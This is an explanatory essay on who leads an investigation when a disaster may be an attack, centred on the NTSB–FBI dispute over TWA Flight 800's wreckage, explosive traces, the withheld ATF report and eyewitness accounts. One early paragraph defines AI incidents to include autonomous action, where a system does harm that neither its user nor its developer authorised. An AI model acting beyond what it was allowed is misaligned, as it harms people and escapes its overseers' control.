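# Attack or accident: who led the investigation, from TWA Flight 800 to the 2003 blackout and the AI incidents of 2026

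## Crash investigators, criminal investigators and the rules before 1996

After a disaster, investigators often don't know at first whether someone caused it on purpose, and finding out can take an hour or more than a year. Until then, safety and criminal investigators both have a claim on the same evidence. Safety investigators want to learn what failed so that it does not fail again, while criminal investigators want to learn whether anyone committed a crime and to prove it in court. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) runs the safety investigation after a plane crash, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) runs a criminal one if the crash might be an attack. Their best-known conflict began on 17 July 1996, when TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747 flying from New York to Paris, exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. The FBI investigated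 for sixteen months and found no evidence of a crime. The NTSB traced the break-up to an explosion in the centre fuel tank.

The same uncertainty can follow a power failure or an incident involving an artificial intelligence (AI) system. An AI incident may result from misuse, where a person uses the system to do harm; malfunction, where the system fails at its task and nobody meant any harm; or autonomous action, where the system does something harmful that neither its user nor its developer instructed or authorised.

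### How the NTSB works

The NTSB was created in 1967 and separated from the Department of Transportation under a 1974 act. The NTSB's introduction to its work explains that it needs this independence because it often has to examine what the department's own agencies did to cause an accident. It can investigate and make recommendations, but it cannot write regulations or punish anyone. Its recommendations carry weight only if they are timely and people trust them. The Board is also small. The U.S. House of Representatives heard during the 1995–96 Congress that it was running on $38.8 million a year.

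When an airliner crashes, the Board sends a go-team, which the NTSB describes as three or four to more than a dozen specialists, drawn from a duty roster and reachable at any hour. (The team for TWA 800 had ten people, according to *FIREBALL* (Kallstrom, 2016), a memoir by the man who then ran the FBI's New York office.) An investigator-in-charge runs the inquiry, and each specialist heads a working group on one subject: the crew and the flight's history, the airframe, the engines, the hydraulic and electrical systems, air traffic control, weather, human performance, or survival. One of the five Board members travels with the team and briefs reporters at least once a day, giving confirmed facts without speculating about the cause.

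Most of the people in those working groups do not work for the NTSB. The Board has about 400 employees and investigates some 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, so it borrows expertise from the companies and unions involved, an arrangement called the party system. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, is a party by law, and the Board picks the others for their expertise. These include the airline, the makers of the airframe and engines, and the pilots' and flight attendants' unions. A big investigation can bring together more than 100 specialists from as many as a dozen parties, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual*, and they all report to the NTSB. The Board excludes lawyers and anyone who represents claimants or insurers, and it tells the parties that taking part is a privilege that confers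 no rights. The parties check the factual reports for accuracy before the Board puts them in a public file, the docket, and they may propose their own findings, but they take no part in the analysis.

The obvious objection to this arrangement is that a manufacturer helps to examine its own product. *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), a RAND study that the Board commissioned, concluded that the arrangement works well in most circumstances despite these conflicts of interest. Criminal investigators have a different worry, which is that employees of the airline and the manufacturer handle the evidence every day, and any of them might turn out to be a witness or a suspect.

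At the end of an investigation, the five Board members vote on the "probable cause" of the accident. In criminal law, probable cause is the standard that police must meet for an arrest or a search warrant, but the NTSB uses the term for a formal finding of why an accident happened, meant to help prevent others. In the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* (2002), the record of a July 1999 hearing, the Board's chairman, Jim Hall, wrote that nobody should equate probable cause with fault, which is a matter for the courts. The law supports this distinction by keeping the Board's analysis and its finding out of evidence in any lawsuit. But Daniel Campbell, the Board's former general counsel, told the same hearing that its factual findings are admissible and that lawyers question its investigators under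 oath "at length".

### What the FBI needs from the same evidence

The FBI works towards a trial. In *FBI Laboratory Support in TWA 800*, his Senate testimony as head of the New York office, Schiliro (1999) traced the FBI's authority over a crash to federal statutes, including those on terrorism, destruction of aircraft, crime aboard aircraft and false statements. If the case reaches court, a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt while a defence lawyer looks for weaknesses. This explains much of what looks like obstinacy in the way agents handle wreckage.

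Chain of custody is the record of who held a piece of evidence, when, and what they did to it. Agents tag an object where they find it, lock it up, and log every transfer and test. If the log has a gap, the defence can say that somebody contaminated or switched the object. John Goglia, a member of the NTSB at the time of the TWA crash, wrote in AIN's *TWA 800... 10 years later* (2006) that courts require a continuous and unbroken chain. American courts are usually less strict than that, and often let jurors decide how much a gap matters. The FBI could not meet Goglia's standard off Long Island, where over a million items had to be recovered, most of them from the sea floor. Schiliro claimed only "the best possible chain of custody". But agents can't know on the first night which gap will matter, so it is safest to treat every scrap as an exhibit.

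Criminal investigators keep evidence secret for similar reasons. A suspect who learns what the laboratory has found can flee or destroy his remaining materials. A witness who has read about the evidence may mistake what he read for his own memory. Federal rules also forbid prosecutors from revealing what happens before a grand jury, the panel that decides whether to bring charges.

Prosecutors also have a duty that favours openness. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) the Supreme Court held that they must give the defence any evidence favourable to the accused that is material to guilt or punishment. In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995) it added that they must find out about any such evidence known to others acting for the government in the case, including the police. So if a government metallurgist writes a memo saying that the fuel tank probably exploded without a bomb, and prosecutors later charge someone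 with bombing the plane, the defence lawyer is likely to get the memo and read it to the jury. The duty is meant to bring such doubts into the open, but it can also give an investigator a motive to stop a doubtful colleague from writing anything down, or to withhold what the colleague wrote. In the Senate Committee on the Judiciary's *Administrative Oversight of the Investigation of TWA Flight 800* (2000), the record of a hearing in May 1999, Senator Charles Grassley accused the FBI of withholding another agency's report, and the Bureau denied hiding it. Prosecutors never charged anyone over TWA 800, so no defendant could invoke the duty.

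### One piece of wreckage

If a diver brings up a panel of aluminium skin, torn along one edge and pitted on one face, the NTSB and the FBI both want a tag recording where it lay, though their interests later diverge. The NTSB can use the position to work out when the panel left the aircraft, and the tag gives the FBI the first entry in its chain of custody.

A safety metallurgist wants to clean the torn edge of an aircraft panel, examine it under a microscope and perhaps saw out a piece, because the broken surface shows whether the metal cracked slowly over years or tore all at once, and from which direction the force came. An FBI agent wants a chemist to swab the panel for explosives before anyone cleans it, and wants it kept whole so that a defence expert can repeat the work. The two agencies can resolve much of this conflict by swabbing first, then photographing, then sawing, with both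 in the room. But this takes time, and if the tear began with a fault common to the whole fleet, other aircraft are flying with that fault in the meantime. The U.S. Congress faced a similar problem in 1981, when it required that tests on surface vehicles, track and pipeline parts preserve evidence "to the maximum extent feasible", so far as the needs of the investigation allowed.

The agencies also differ over who may see the panel and what the public is told about it. The NTSB would show it to a manufacturer's engineer in the structures group, who knows what the part looks like when it is sound. A prosecutor may see that engineer as an employee of a future defendant, even if there was no bomb, because falsifying a maintenance record is also a crime. The FBI looked for intentional violations of that kind in the TWA case. The Board member would like to describe the panel at the evening briefing,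 and a photograph of it will end up in the public docket, but the agent would rather that nobody outside the investigation knew it existed.

Judges and prosecutors have stopped safety work for such reasons. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *National Transportation Safety Board Amendments* (2000) reported that court orders had kept the NTSB from testing critical components and that its investigators had been unable to interview some operators. The committee said criminal inquiries had affected the investigations of the 1996 ValuJet crash in Florida, the crash of a Fine Air cargo jet and a grade-crossing collision in Indiana. It was recommending changes that the NTSB had asked for, so its account largely reflects the Board's view. The difficulty with interviews is still plausible, because a mechanic who would tell a safety investigator about his mistake has good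 reason to say nothing if an FBI agent is in the room. A speaker before the U.S. House of Representatives made the same point about anyone who fears prison for admitting an error.

### The law in July 1996

The U.S. Code then gave an NTSB investigation of an aircraft accident priority over any investigation by another federal department or agency. The NTSB had the right to go first in getting access to the evidence and deciding how to test it. It had to let other agencies take part where appropriate, but they had no say in the finding of probable cause. The rule dated from acts of 1975 and 1981. The law did not specify when the NTSB had to yield to the FBI until Congress added a clause in 2000.

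The NTSB's priority did not stop other agencies from investigating. Under the same section of the Code, they kept their own powers to investigate and to get information directly from witnesses, so the FBI could open a parallel criminal investigation whenever it suspected a crime. The agencies had to exchange "appropriate information" in good time, but the section did not define what was appropriate. The word "accident" was also open to argument, since it does not obviously cover a bombing. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *National Transportation Safety Board Amendments Act of 1999* (1999) recorded that the NTSB wanted a new definition to make clear that its priority held whether the cause was mechanical or sabotage. Grassley maintained that by statute the NTSB should have run the TWA inquiry, and he doubted that the FBI had any authority to lead it. The FBI could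 cite the criminal statutes that Schiliro listed.

In addition to the statute, the NTSB and the FBI had a 1977 agreement on investigating accidents. It was nineteen years old when TWA 800 exploded. It cannot have settled much, because the NTSB told Congress in 1999 that its compromises with criminal investigators might depend on the "circumstances and personalities involved". In 2000 Congress ordered the two agencies to revise the agreement.

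By custom, once it was clear that a crash was a crime, the FBI became the lead agency, directing the investigation, and the NTSB gave whatever help the FBI asked for. The NTSB's own example is a Pacific Southwest Airlines flight that crashed in California on 7 December 1987 with 43 people aboard. A radio message from the crew shortly before the crash led the FBI to open an investigation parallel to the NTSB's. Within days investigators learned that a former employee of the airline had carried a gun aboard and shot the crew, and the FBI took over.

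That custom worked because the answer came in days. It was of little use for a crash with no radio call, most of the wreckage under 120 feet of water and a cause that might take a year or more to find. How many people each agency had could then matter more than the statute. Goglia says the FBI took control on Long Island because it had more people there than the NTSB employed in the whole country.

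### Why investigators suspected sabotage

In the summer of 1996 it was reasonable to suspect a bomb. In December 1988 a bomb in the hold had destroyed Pan Am Flight 103, also a 747, over Lockerbie in Scotland, killing 270 people. Like TWA Flight 800, it had vanished from radar without a distress call. A truck bomb under the World Trade Center killed six people in February 1993, and another killed 168 at the federal building in Oklahoma City in April 1995. At Grassley's hearing, Senator Strom Thurmond cited the two truck bombs to explain why the FBI had moved in so fast.

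He also cited the trial of Ramzi Yousef, who in July 1996 was before a federal court in New York, the city Flight 800 had just left, charged with conspiring to blow up twelve American airliners over the Pacific. Schiliro reminded the Senate that Yousef had already tested the method by hiding a small bomb on an airliner, killing a Japanese passenger. The NTSB was uneasy for its own reason. ValuJet Flight 592 had crashed in Florida two months earlier, and according to AIN columnist Goglia, the Board had not yet established whether that crash was deliberate.

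Grassley told the Senate Committee on the Judiciary that the vast majority of such explosions are accidents, and that an agency with more experience of them would not have assumed sabotage first. This is fair for explosions in general but less helpful for an airliner that blows up in flight, because fuel tank explosions were rare too, as Goglia noted. Schiliro replied that, whether the chance of a crime was 10 per cent or 90, someone with a shoulder-launched missile might still be at large and planning to use another. That is a good reason to start a criminal investigation on the first night, but it has much less bearing on which agency should control the wreckage, or on how long the FBI should keep looking once the metal shows no sign of a blast.

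## TWA Flight 800, 1996 to 2000: the dispute over wreckage and evidence

TWA Flight 800 left Kennedy airport at about 8.19 p.m. on 17 July 1996 and exploded about twelve minutes later. While the plane stood at the gate on a warm day, two of its three air-conditioning units had run for about two and a half hours, according to the NTSB's *In-flight Breakup Over the Atlantic Ocean* (2000). This mattered later because the units sit beneath the centre fuel tank and heat it.

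Investigators had little wreckage to study at first. Donald Kerr, who later ran the FBI Laboratory, told the Senate Committee on the Judiciary that investigators spent the first week recovering bodies and collected only the debris that floated, washed ashore or was brought up with the bodies. Most of the aircraft was still on the sea floor. Witnesses described flare-like objects in the sky to the FBI, and within two days it had missile analysts from the Defense Intelligence Agency sitting in on interviews.

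### How the FBI came to lead

The law gave the NTSB priority, and by custom the FBI took over once it was clear that a crash was a crime. The FBI ran the TWA 800 inquiry for sixteen months, although nobody ever established that the crash was a crime. At the Senate hearing in May 1999, Schiliro agreed that the NTSB leads until someone determines that there was a criminal act, though he thought each case needed its own judgement.

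The FBI gained its position in the investigation partly by being useful. It gave the NTSB a trailer and telephones, and it guarded the wreckage around the clock. The two agencies laid out the aircraft in a hangar, a former Grumman aircraft plant at Calverton on Long Island, but they disagreed even about who had found it. Henry Hughes, a senior NTSB accident investigator, testified that he and some of the Board's managers did. Schiliro wrote that the FBI found it through its local contacts. Hughes estimated that once work began there, FBI agents and other outsiders outnumbered NTSB investigators by about a hundred to one.

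The NTSB also gave up authority it might have kept. Hughes told the senators that Robert Francis, the Board's vice chairman and its senior official on the scene, never came to the daily progress meetings and gave away the Board's authority without, as far as Hughes knew, consulting its staff. He called this absence of leadership the NTSB's most serious error. The Board's chairman, Jim Hall, said much the same in *FBI* (1999), a briefing from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. He blamed the strong personality of James Kallstrom, who ran the FBI's New York office, and the weak personalities of the NTSB officials on Long Island.

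The FBI denied that it had taken over the investigation. Schiliro cited a written agreement with the NTSB, which he dated to September 1973 (before the 1977 agreement described above), under which any criminal investigation would run "concurrently and in coordination" with the Board's. The two agencies did run parallel investigations, but the FBI was in effect the lead agency. It controlled the building, the cameras and the movement of evidence to the laboratories, and Kallstrom and Schiliro both told GAO that the FBI had decided what information the NTSB would get and when.

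William Tobin, the FBI's chief metallurgist in 1996, had worked on transport disasters with the NTSB for about 25 years. He testified that before Flight 800, the Bureau's practice was to send a metallurgist and a few local agents, who could call for more help if they saw signs of a crime, and that this had worked very well. The NTSB had the same legal priority in 1996 as in earlier years, but suspicion of a crime was stronger, the FBI sent more agents, and different people were in charge. Tobin concluded that the system needed only fine-tuning. One could also conclude that the statute had been weak for years, and that nobody noticed because the FBI had never before sent so many agents.

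### Inside the Calverton hangar

The FBI treated every item in the hangar as possible evidence for a trial. Signs banned cameras. At first only FBI photographers could take pictures, the Bureau developed all the film, and the prints had to stay in the building. This hampered safety investigators, who photograph wreckage constantly because people move it and it corrodes.

Frank Zakar, an NTSB metallurgist who spent the first three months there, testified that the two agencies soon reached a compromise that let NTSB staff take photographs if they wore red vests. But he handed in one roll of film, then two or three more, and never saw any of them again. The later rolls showed the layout of the whole operation, which his managers in Washington had asked about. His supervisor, Michael Marx, chief of the Board's materials laboratory, lost the pictures an FBI photographer took for him in October.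 Marx complained to the NTSB's directors in November and, with their backing, brought in his own camera despite the signs. A senior FBI official eventually let him use it.

Schiliro said the FBI kept negatives because prosecutors would need the originals in court. He also said the NTSB had no photographic laboratory on hand and would have used commercial shops, where pictures might leak to the press and distress the families. These are good reasons to keep negatives, but they don't justify withholding prints. Schiliro himself wrote to the committee that the FBI should have given Zakar his prints. By then the FBI had searched its files for the negatives and had not found them.

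Hughes had a longer list of complaints, drawn from notes he made at the time. He understood that 28 of the 32 evidence teams the FBI sent had little or no forensic training, and after a few months the FBI asked him to teach newcomers a four-hour class on the basics. He testified that agents at the medical examiner's office mixed up the victims' clothing, kept patchy records of where it came from, and stored it wet in a refrigerated truck instead of drying and wrapping it. Seven or eight weeks later, the truck's cooling unit ran out of diesel for a day and a half, and the clothing went mouldy and lost any value as evidence. Agents also took the covers off many of the seats and threw them into a dumpster, where Hughes later found them along with some missing seats.

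He had seen one agent trying to flatten a piece of wreckage with a hammer, and another pulling at a fragment with pliers before anyone had photographed it. Parts disappeared from his hangar, and he said that after he complained, the FBI found two or three of its own agents there at 3 a.m. one Saturday. The FBI told the committee that it knew of no unauthorised entry. Another agent let a psychic in to look at the wreckage, which Schiliro admitted was a mistake.

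The NTSB also had trouble finding out which parts the FBI had sent to its laboratory in Washington. Zakar said that it could take several days, and that agents would read him the items aloud but would not give him a written list. Hughes told the committee that there was no log of evidence sent for testing, despite months of complaints from all the parties to the investigation, and that some questions about those items were still unanswered in 1999.

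Schiliro did not dispute that agents had made some of these mistakes, but he asked the committee to weigh them against the scale of the recovery and the fact that the searchers had found every victim. Kerr, who had joined the FBI only in October 1997, relied on his staff. They told him that many seat cushions had come out of the sea loose and soaked in fuel, so nobody could have said where they belonged, and that a blast would have marked the metal seat frames most clearly. Kerr's written statement said that chemists had sampled all the recovered seats, but Hughes testified that the tags he had tied to unexamined seats were still attached. The Bureau's own papers do little to settle this, since one puts the number of chemical swabs and vacuum samples at over 9,000 and another mentions just over 2,000 swabs.

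Grassley's staff had chosen the critical witnesses after a two-year review, and Grassley often led them towards the answers he expected. But they were under oath and were less one-sided than he was. Hughes praised the agents he worked with daily, and Zakar thought his film might have gone astray simply because too many people were handling it. Both also told the committee that the NTSB had done little about their complaints.

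If their account is even roughly right, the mishandling was a greater danger to a prosecution than to the safety inquiry. A lawyer defending an alleged bomber could have asked at trial why the victims' clothes had rotted, who had been in the hangar at night and where the log was. The FBI had taken control of the evidence to prevent such questions. The NTSB's case rested mainly on metal, most of which survived, and Tobin said that metallurgists from both agencies had examined every recovered piece together at least once.

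### Three traces of explosive

Tobin arrived at Calverton on 4 August 1996, thinking that the crash looked like a bombing. During his first days, FBI chemists found traces of high explosive on the wreckage three times. After each of the first two finds, he examined the surrounding metal and saw no blast damage. Each time he urged his colleagues to look into the aircraft's history. As a Marine in Vietnam he had carried plastic explosive and knew how easily it rubs off, so he suggested that the aircraft might have carried troops, or that police might have used it to train sniffer dogs.

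The third trace was RDX, a military explosive. By Tobin's account, Kallstrom came to him very excited and said that they now had proof of a bomb. Tobin replied that if chemists found residue inside a cardboard box whose sides were not even bulging, whatever left the residue had not exploded in the box. Kallstrom, he testified, put his face about six inches away and told him in graphic terms that it was a bomb. Tobin warned him that, as a metallurgist, he would not support announcing that it was. On 13 August he wrote to his supervisor that he was "underwhelmed by the finding of RDX". Others in the hangar were keeping score, with three points for the bomb technicians and none for Tobin.

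The FBI told the public about the residue on 23 August and about further traces a week later. Both statements were accurate, and both said that the FBI could not conclude that a bomb had destroyed the aircraft. Tobin believed that Kallstrom would have announced a bomb without his warning. Kerr said that senior scientists advised caution and that Kallstrom's office and the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, took the advice. The two accounts are compatible, since Tobin may have been one of the people urging caution. Kallstrom did not testify at the hearing, so the committee did not hear his side.

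The explanation came in September 1996, when the FAA announced that the aircraft had been used in a training exercise for bomb-sniffing dogs. The FBI traced the exercise to the St Louis airport police, who had held it on 10 June, five weeks before the crash. It found the residue consistent with the explosives they had used. The FBI also partly confirmed Tobin's other guess. The aircraft had carried troops on 1 and 2 April 1996, including eight bomb-disposal specialists, but they had all worn new uniforms and gear, and the FBI thought it unlikely that they had left any residue.

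"Consistent with" is weaker than proof, and one can ask how traces from June survived until the crash and then a period in the sea. Kerr called finding any residue after immersion a major scientific feat. But the case against a bomb did not depend on the dog exercise. Tobin had made his argument weeks before anybody knew about the exercise, and it would have held even if the source of the residue had remained unknown.

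### What the wreckage showed

A high explosive loads metal far more suddenly than a fuel explosion does, and this "impulsive loading" breaks the metal in a recognisable way. Tobin found no sign of it on any piece. He also had a second argument against a missile. An object entering from outside would have to pass through several layers of structure to reach the fuel tank, but where one layer had a piece missing, he could trace the path inwards to an undamaged part. Some of the holes also ran from the inside outwards, as one would expect after an explosion in the tank.

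Tobin struggled to correct a claim about a gap on the right side of the aircraft. The FBI supervisor at the hangar was telling visiting officials that about 3.5 to 6 inches of metal were missing there, which was wide enough for the kind of shoulder-launched missile that worried investigators most. Tobin cut out cardboard shapes, matched the broken edges and unfolded a bent section, until the supervisor agreed that the gap was only 1 to 1.5 inches wide. The next day, Tobin heard him give the old figure to another group of visitors. Tobin tried again, but two days later the supervisor was back to using the old figure.

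By early to mid-September, Tobin said, the FBI's bomb technicians and metallurgists and the NTSB all agreed that there was no sign of bomb or missile damage, and Kerr's statement supports him. That autumn's dispute was therefore mostly between the scientists and the FBI managers running the case, who wanted more tests. At one point the managers ordered Tobin to have 1,000 random samples cut from the aircraft and put through what they called a metallurgy machine. He refused, partly because the request made no scientific sense to him and partly because he regarded the aircraft as the NTSB's. The managers also brought in Brookhaven National Laboratory to study small holes in the fuselage, although Marx objected that its scientists had never examined aircraft wreckage.

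Schiliro defended the extra testing. As he understood it, nobody in the U.S. government had forensic data on what a missile does to a large airliner, so the investigators had nothing to compare the wreckage with. He asked Grassley to imagine the reaction if the FBI had relied on magnifying glasses and later learned that it had missed a sophisticated crime. This is a serious argument, especially for a warhead that bursts close to an aircraft without hitting it, but it gives little support for the 1,000 random samples. It does justify the tests at an air force base in Arizona, where investigators blew up warheads beside old fuselages and found that the damage did not match the wreckage.

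The NTSB had not ruled out a bomb or missile either. Thurmond pointed out to Tobin that as late as June 1997, Hall had told Congress the Board was pursuing six possible causes, including a missile exploding nearby and a small charge placed in or near the tank. Tobin replied that the Board had been convinced early on that the tank had exploded but could not explain the spark, so it had to keep considering every possible source. In 1997 the Board paid for test explosions inside another 747 at Bruntingthorpe, England. Tobin's colleague Michael Smith reported that even the smallest charges left obvious damage, and that nothing in the TWA 800 wreckage resembled it.

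Around the start of December 1996 the NTSB set up a group of specialists to work out from the fractures the order in which the aircraft had broken apart. Marx said their task was to establish whether the tank explosion had come first or had been set off by earlier damage, not to find the spark. The location of the debris also helped establish the order. Andrew Vita, an assistant director of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, and Firearms (ATF), said the nose had fallen in one place and the wings and engines farther along the flight path, so the front of the aircraft had broken away in the air and the rest had flown on. Searchers eventually recovered about 96 per cent of the aircraft.

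Other evidence supported the same conclusion. The NTSB found fire damage only in particular areas, including the inside of the centre tank and the floor and seats above it. No radar return resembled a missile approaching the aircraft. A group of doctors and investigators compared the victims' injuries with their assigned seats and with damage to 422 of the 455 seats, looking for a cluster that would indicate a bomb. They found none, and an expert working for the FBI judged a localised explosion in the cabin "highly unlikely". The medical evidence does not cover the baggage holds or the tank, so conclusions about those areas depend on the metal wreckage.

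### The ATF report

ATF was then part of the Treasury and investigated all kinds of fires and explosions, including accidental ones. Its agents had worked at Calverton from the start, at the FBI's invitation, although Hughes recalled days when somebody told them to sit at the picnic tables. In December 1996 three of ATF's certified fire investigators briefed Vita on their conclusions. He had them write a report, which they signed on 20 January 1997.

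They concluded that a mixture of fuel vapour and air had exploded in the centre tank. The pattern of damage suggested to them that the explosion began in the tank's second compartment from the rear, on the right-hand side. The only thing there that could have made a spark was a fuel-level probe, so they named it as the probable source. But the probe would have needed a surge of electricity from somewhere else, and they could not say from where. Some of the tank's pumps and probes were still missing. Vita told the Senate Committee on the Judiciary that the report was an opinion based on the evidence available at the time, and that they would revise it if more parts were found.

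On 13 March the head of ATF's New York office took the report to Kallstrom. According to GAO, Kallstrom first refused it, then reluctantly accepted it and said he did not want the NTSB to have it. He called Raymond Kelly, a longtime friend and the Treasury under secretary for enforcement. Kelly ordered ATF's director, John Magaw, to give the report only to the FBI. Kelly later said he had regarded the FBI as the lead agency and believed it would pass the report on. Magaw and Vita disagreed with the order but obeyed it. In a note to himself, Vita wrote that perhaps 100 similar aircraft had the same possible design flaw, and that ATF had orders to withhold the information "for no compelling good reason to risk hundreds of human lives".

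Kallstrom's reasons have to be inferred. Another of Vita's notes reads "Kallstrom upset with report, locks him into eliminating missile", but Vita had heard this through two other people. Schiliro told the hearing that Kallstrom thought the report premature. He added that if the FBI had found a defendant, it would have wanted its information to be consistent with a final conclusion. Schiliro thus came close to admitting the fear that Grassley had described, that a defence lawyer would get the report and use it.

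On the Friday before the hearing, Grassley's subcommittee found a letter from Kallstrom to Hall among documents that the FBI had delivered at its request. It was dated 17 March 1997 and said that a copy of the report was enclosed. Most of the letter was a complaint about ATF, whose work it called "unsolicited and premature". The letter was unsigned. Schiliro testified that file copies are never signed, that he had no doubt the original had gone out, and that any suggestion of hiding the report was "ludicrous". GAO then investigated for seven weeks. The NTSB had no record of receiving the report, and its senior officials were certain that the FBI had never given it to them. The unsigned letter in the New York file appeared to be an original, ready for signature, and an FBI official suggested that someone might have filed it by mistake before Kallstrom signed it. Kallstrom and Schiliro still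 believed that the report had gone to the NTSB, but both now acknowledged that it might not have. A clerical error is possible, and it would have had the same effect as the instruction that Kallstrom had given ATF four days before the date on the letter.

Kallstrom and Schiliro also told GAO that, in general, the FBI withheld information because some of it was classified or sensitive, and because they distrusted the party system, since Boeing and TWA stood to lose a great deal if the cause was mechanical. This could explain why the FBI held back a CIA study that concluded no missile had hit the aircraft. It is a poor explanation for withholding the ATF report, which dealt with wreckage that the NTSB already had. Vita also told the committee that ATF's people had worked in teams that included Boeing, TWA and the pilots' union.

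### Did the dispute delay safety action?

Grassley accused the FBI of risking public safety. The NTSB's grievance was that it could not cite the report in public, because it had only an unofficial copy from someone at ATF. GAO found that the Board therefore could not use the report to help persuade the FAA to make airlines act faster on the centre tank.

But the NTSB already knew what was in the report. When Vita heard that the FBI was resisting, he asked one of the three investigators how much the Board knew. The investigator told him that NTSB staff had collaborated on much of the work and were very familiar with the findings. Vita said he had been comfortable with that, because he cared that the information reached the right people, with or without the document. His alarmed note shows that he was less comfortable at the time. He was right about the Board's knowledge, though, because it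 had already acted on the same theory, sending the FAA recommendations about fuel tanks on 13 December 1996, five weeks before ATF's investigators signed their report.

Manufacturers and regulators had accepted that an airliner's fuel tank might contain explosive vapour, and relied on keeping every spark away from it. The Board challenged this approach in its recommendations, asking the FAA to require changes that would stop the vapour from becoming explosive, such as filling the empty part of the tank with nitrogen or insulating the tank from the heat of the air-conditioning units. Until manufacturers could make such changes, the Board wanted airlines to manage their fuel so that the tanks stayed cooler.

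Two days later an FBI agent, Dennis Smith, wrote to his managers that the recommendations were premature and ill-timed. Smith, a pilot who had attended NTSB accident schools, thought the Board lacked the scientific basis for them. Schiliro told the committee that some of the parties to the investigation shared this view. He said that Smith's note was one man's professional opinion and that the FBI had never publicised it or tried to delay the recommendations, and nothing in the hearing record contradicts him.

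The later dates also suggest that the FBI did not cause most of the delay. The FBI ended its active investigation in November 1997, but the FAA did not order manufacturers to search their fuel-tank designs for possible ignition sources until 2001. Its rule on making the vapour less flammable came in July 2008, more than eleven years after the Board had asked for it. The ATF report might have helped in 1997, since a law-enforcement agency with no stake in aviation was endorsing the NTSB's theory, but it would not have given the Board the proof of the spark that it lacked. The report had also spent more than seven weeks inside ATF and the Treasury before Kallstrom saw it.

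The dispute may have caused delays earlier, between July and December 1996. Marx waited weeks for photographs that never came, and Zakar spent days finding out where parts had gone. But nobody at the hearing estimated how much sooner the recommendations could have appeared without it, and much of the wreckage was not recovered until the autumn.

Some of the FBI's work also helped the NTSB. When bad weather ended the diving in November 1996, the FBI hired four scallop trawlers to rake the sea floor until the end of April, with two agents on each. It conducted more than 7,000 interviews, including some with people who had been on the aircraft's previous flight, from Athens. Schiliro wrote that the FBI had insisted on rebuilding a 92-foot section of the fuselage, over the objections of many senior NTSB managers. The NTSB would have struggled to pay for much of this work. The FBI also checked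 the luggage, the cargo and the nearby warships and found nothing, which made a fuel-tank explosion easier to believe.

### The probable cause

The NTSB adopted its final report on 23 August 2000, just over four years after the crash. It found that the probable cause was an explosion of the centre fuel tank, after something ignited the mixture of fuel vapour and air inside. American airliners burn Jet A, a kerosene with a flash point of at least 100°F, below which it gives off too little vapour to catch fire readily. The outside air was only about 81°F that evening, but the tank sat above running air-conditioning units, which heated it. The Board listed two contributing factors, the belief that designers could prevent explosions solely by excluding every source of ignition and the design of the 747, which put heat sources under the tank with no way to limit the heat reaching it or make the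 vapour nonflammable.

The Board was much less sure about the spark, and said it could not determine the source of ignition with certainty. Of the sources it had evaluated, it thought the most likely was a short circuit outside the tank that sent too much voltage into the tank through the fuel gauge wiring. ATF's investigators had proposed something close to this in January 1997, when they suspected a fuel probe but could not find the current that had reached it. The Board had a likely route for that current, but it never identified the particular short circuit, and people who reject its finding still cite that omission.

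## TWA Flight 800: the eyewitnesses and the CIA animation

People who reject the Board's finding also cite the eyewitnesses. Hundreds of people on and around Long Island saw something in the sky that evening, and dozens told the FBI about a light that rose and ended in an explosion. In *Witnesses*, a set of slides on the NTSB's study of these accounts, Mayer called them the "first and only indication of a missile attack". The wreckage showed no missile damage, but investigators still had to explain what the witnesses had seen. In November 1997 the FBI showed the public a CIA-made film that offered an explanation.

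### How the FBI collected the accounts

In the days after the crash, the NTSB announced that it would form a group to interview witnesses. Criminal investigators wanted the accounts kept confidential while their own inquiry was open, so the NTSB deferred to them and did not use the party system for the interviews. Instead, one NTSB investigator read the FBI's interview notes and told his colleagues what was in them.

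In November 1996 the FBI agreed to let the Board see witness papers with the names blacked out. A small NTSB group read them, conducted a few interviews in cooperation with the FBI, and disbanded. The Board then planned to present the witness evidence at its public hearing in December 1997, but the FBI objected and the Board dropped the subject. According to The Village Voice's *High Ranking Military Officers Independent Investigators Pilots and Eyewitnesses Believe a Missle*, the FBI objected because prosecutors might need the testimony if the crash became a criminal case.

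In April 1998 the FBI supplied witness documents that could be published, and a second NTSB group, with members from Boeing, TWA, the FAA and two unions, began reviewing them. The Board learned who the witnesses were about 21 months after the crash. The group decided against interviewing most of the witnesses again, partly because memories are most accurate right after an event. It made one exception, for an airline captain who had watched from the air.

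So the Board had to rely on summaries written by FBI agents. The FBI produced no verbatim records and did not ask witnesses to check or correct the summaries. Days or weeks sometimes passed before anyone typed up the handwritten notes, according to the NTSB's *Response to Petition for Reconsideration* (2014), and the second group avoided calling the summaries "statements". An FBI agent told the group that his colleagues had tended to record details relevant to a missile rather than everything the witness described. Some agents used a list of suggested questions that included "How long did the missile fly?"

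A question like that can lead witnesses to describe something they didn't see. The NTSB cited an experiment in which the psychologists Smith and Ellsworth showed people a video of a staged bank robbery, then asked what "the other guy's gun" had looked like, although that robber had no gun. People who thought the questioner had seen the video were much more likely to describe a gun than people who thought he had not. Witnesses on Long Island had good reason to think that an FBI agent with a missile expert beside him knew more than they did. In one summary, a witness sees a fireball "upon impact", but the only other object mentioned in the sky is a rising red ball.

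### What the witnesses reported

The second group found 736 witness accounts in the papers. In 599 of them the witness reported a fireball coming down, and 200 of those witnesses said it split in two. The missile theory depends on the 258 witnesses who reported a "streak of light", the group's term for a moving point of light, flare or firework that appeared before any fireball. Most of these accounts fitted the path the Board had calculated for the burning aircraft. But 38 people said the streak rose vertically or nearly so, 18 said it came from the surface and 7 said it came from the horizon. Some people said more than one of these, so the Board counted 56 accounts that did not seem to fit.

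These numbers depend on how one interprets an agent's wording. Goddard (2001), in *TWA Flight 800 Missile Theory*, a page on his personal website, quotes an earlier NTSB study in which 94 per cent of 102 witnesses who described the streak said it came from the surface. If he quotes it correctly, that is about 96 people, compared with 25 in the second group's count who placed its origin at the surface or the horizon. Phrases such as "coming off the beach" may explain part of the gap, since they could mean that the light started on the sand or that it first appeared above the beach. At least three witnesses seemed to say in one interview that the light had started at the surface, but said in a later one that it was already in the air when they first saw it.

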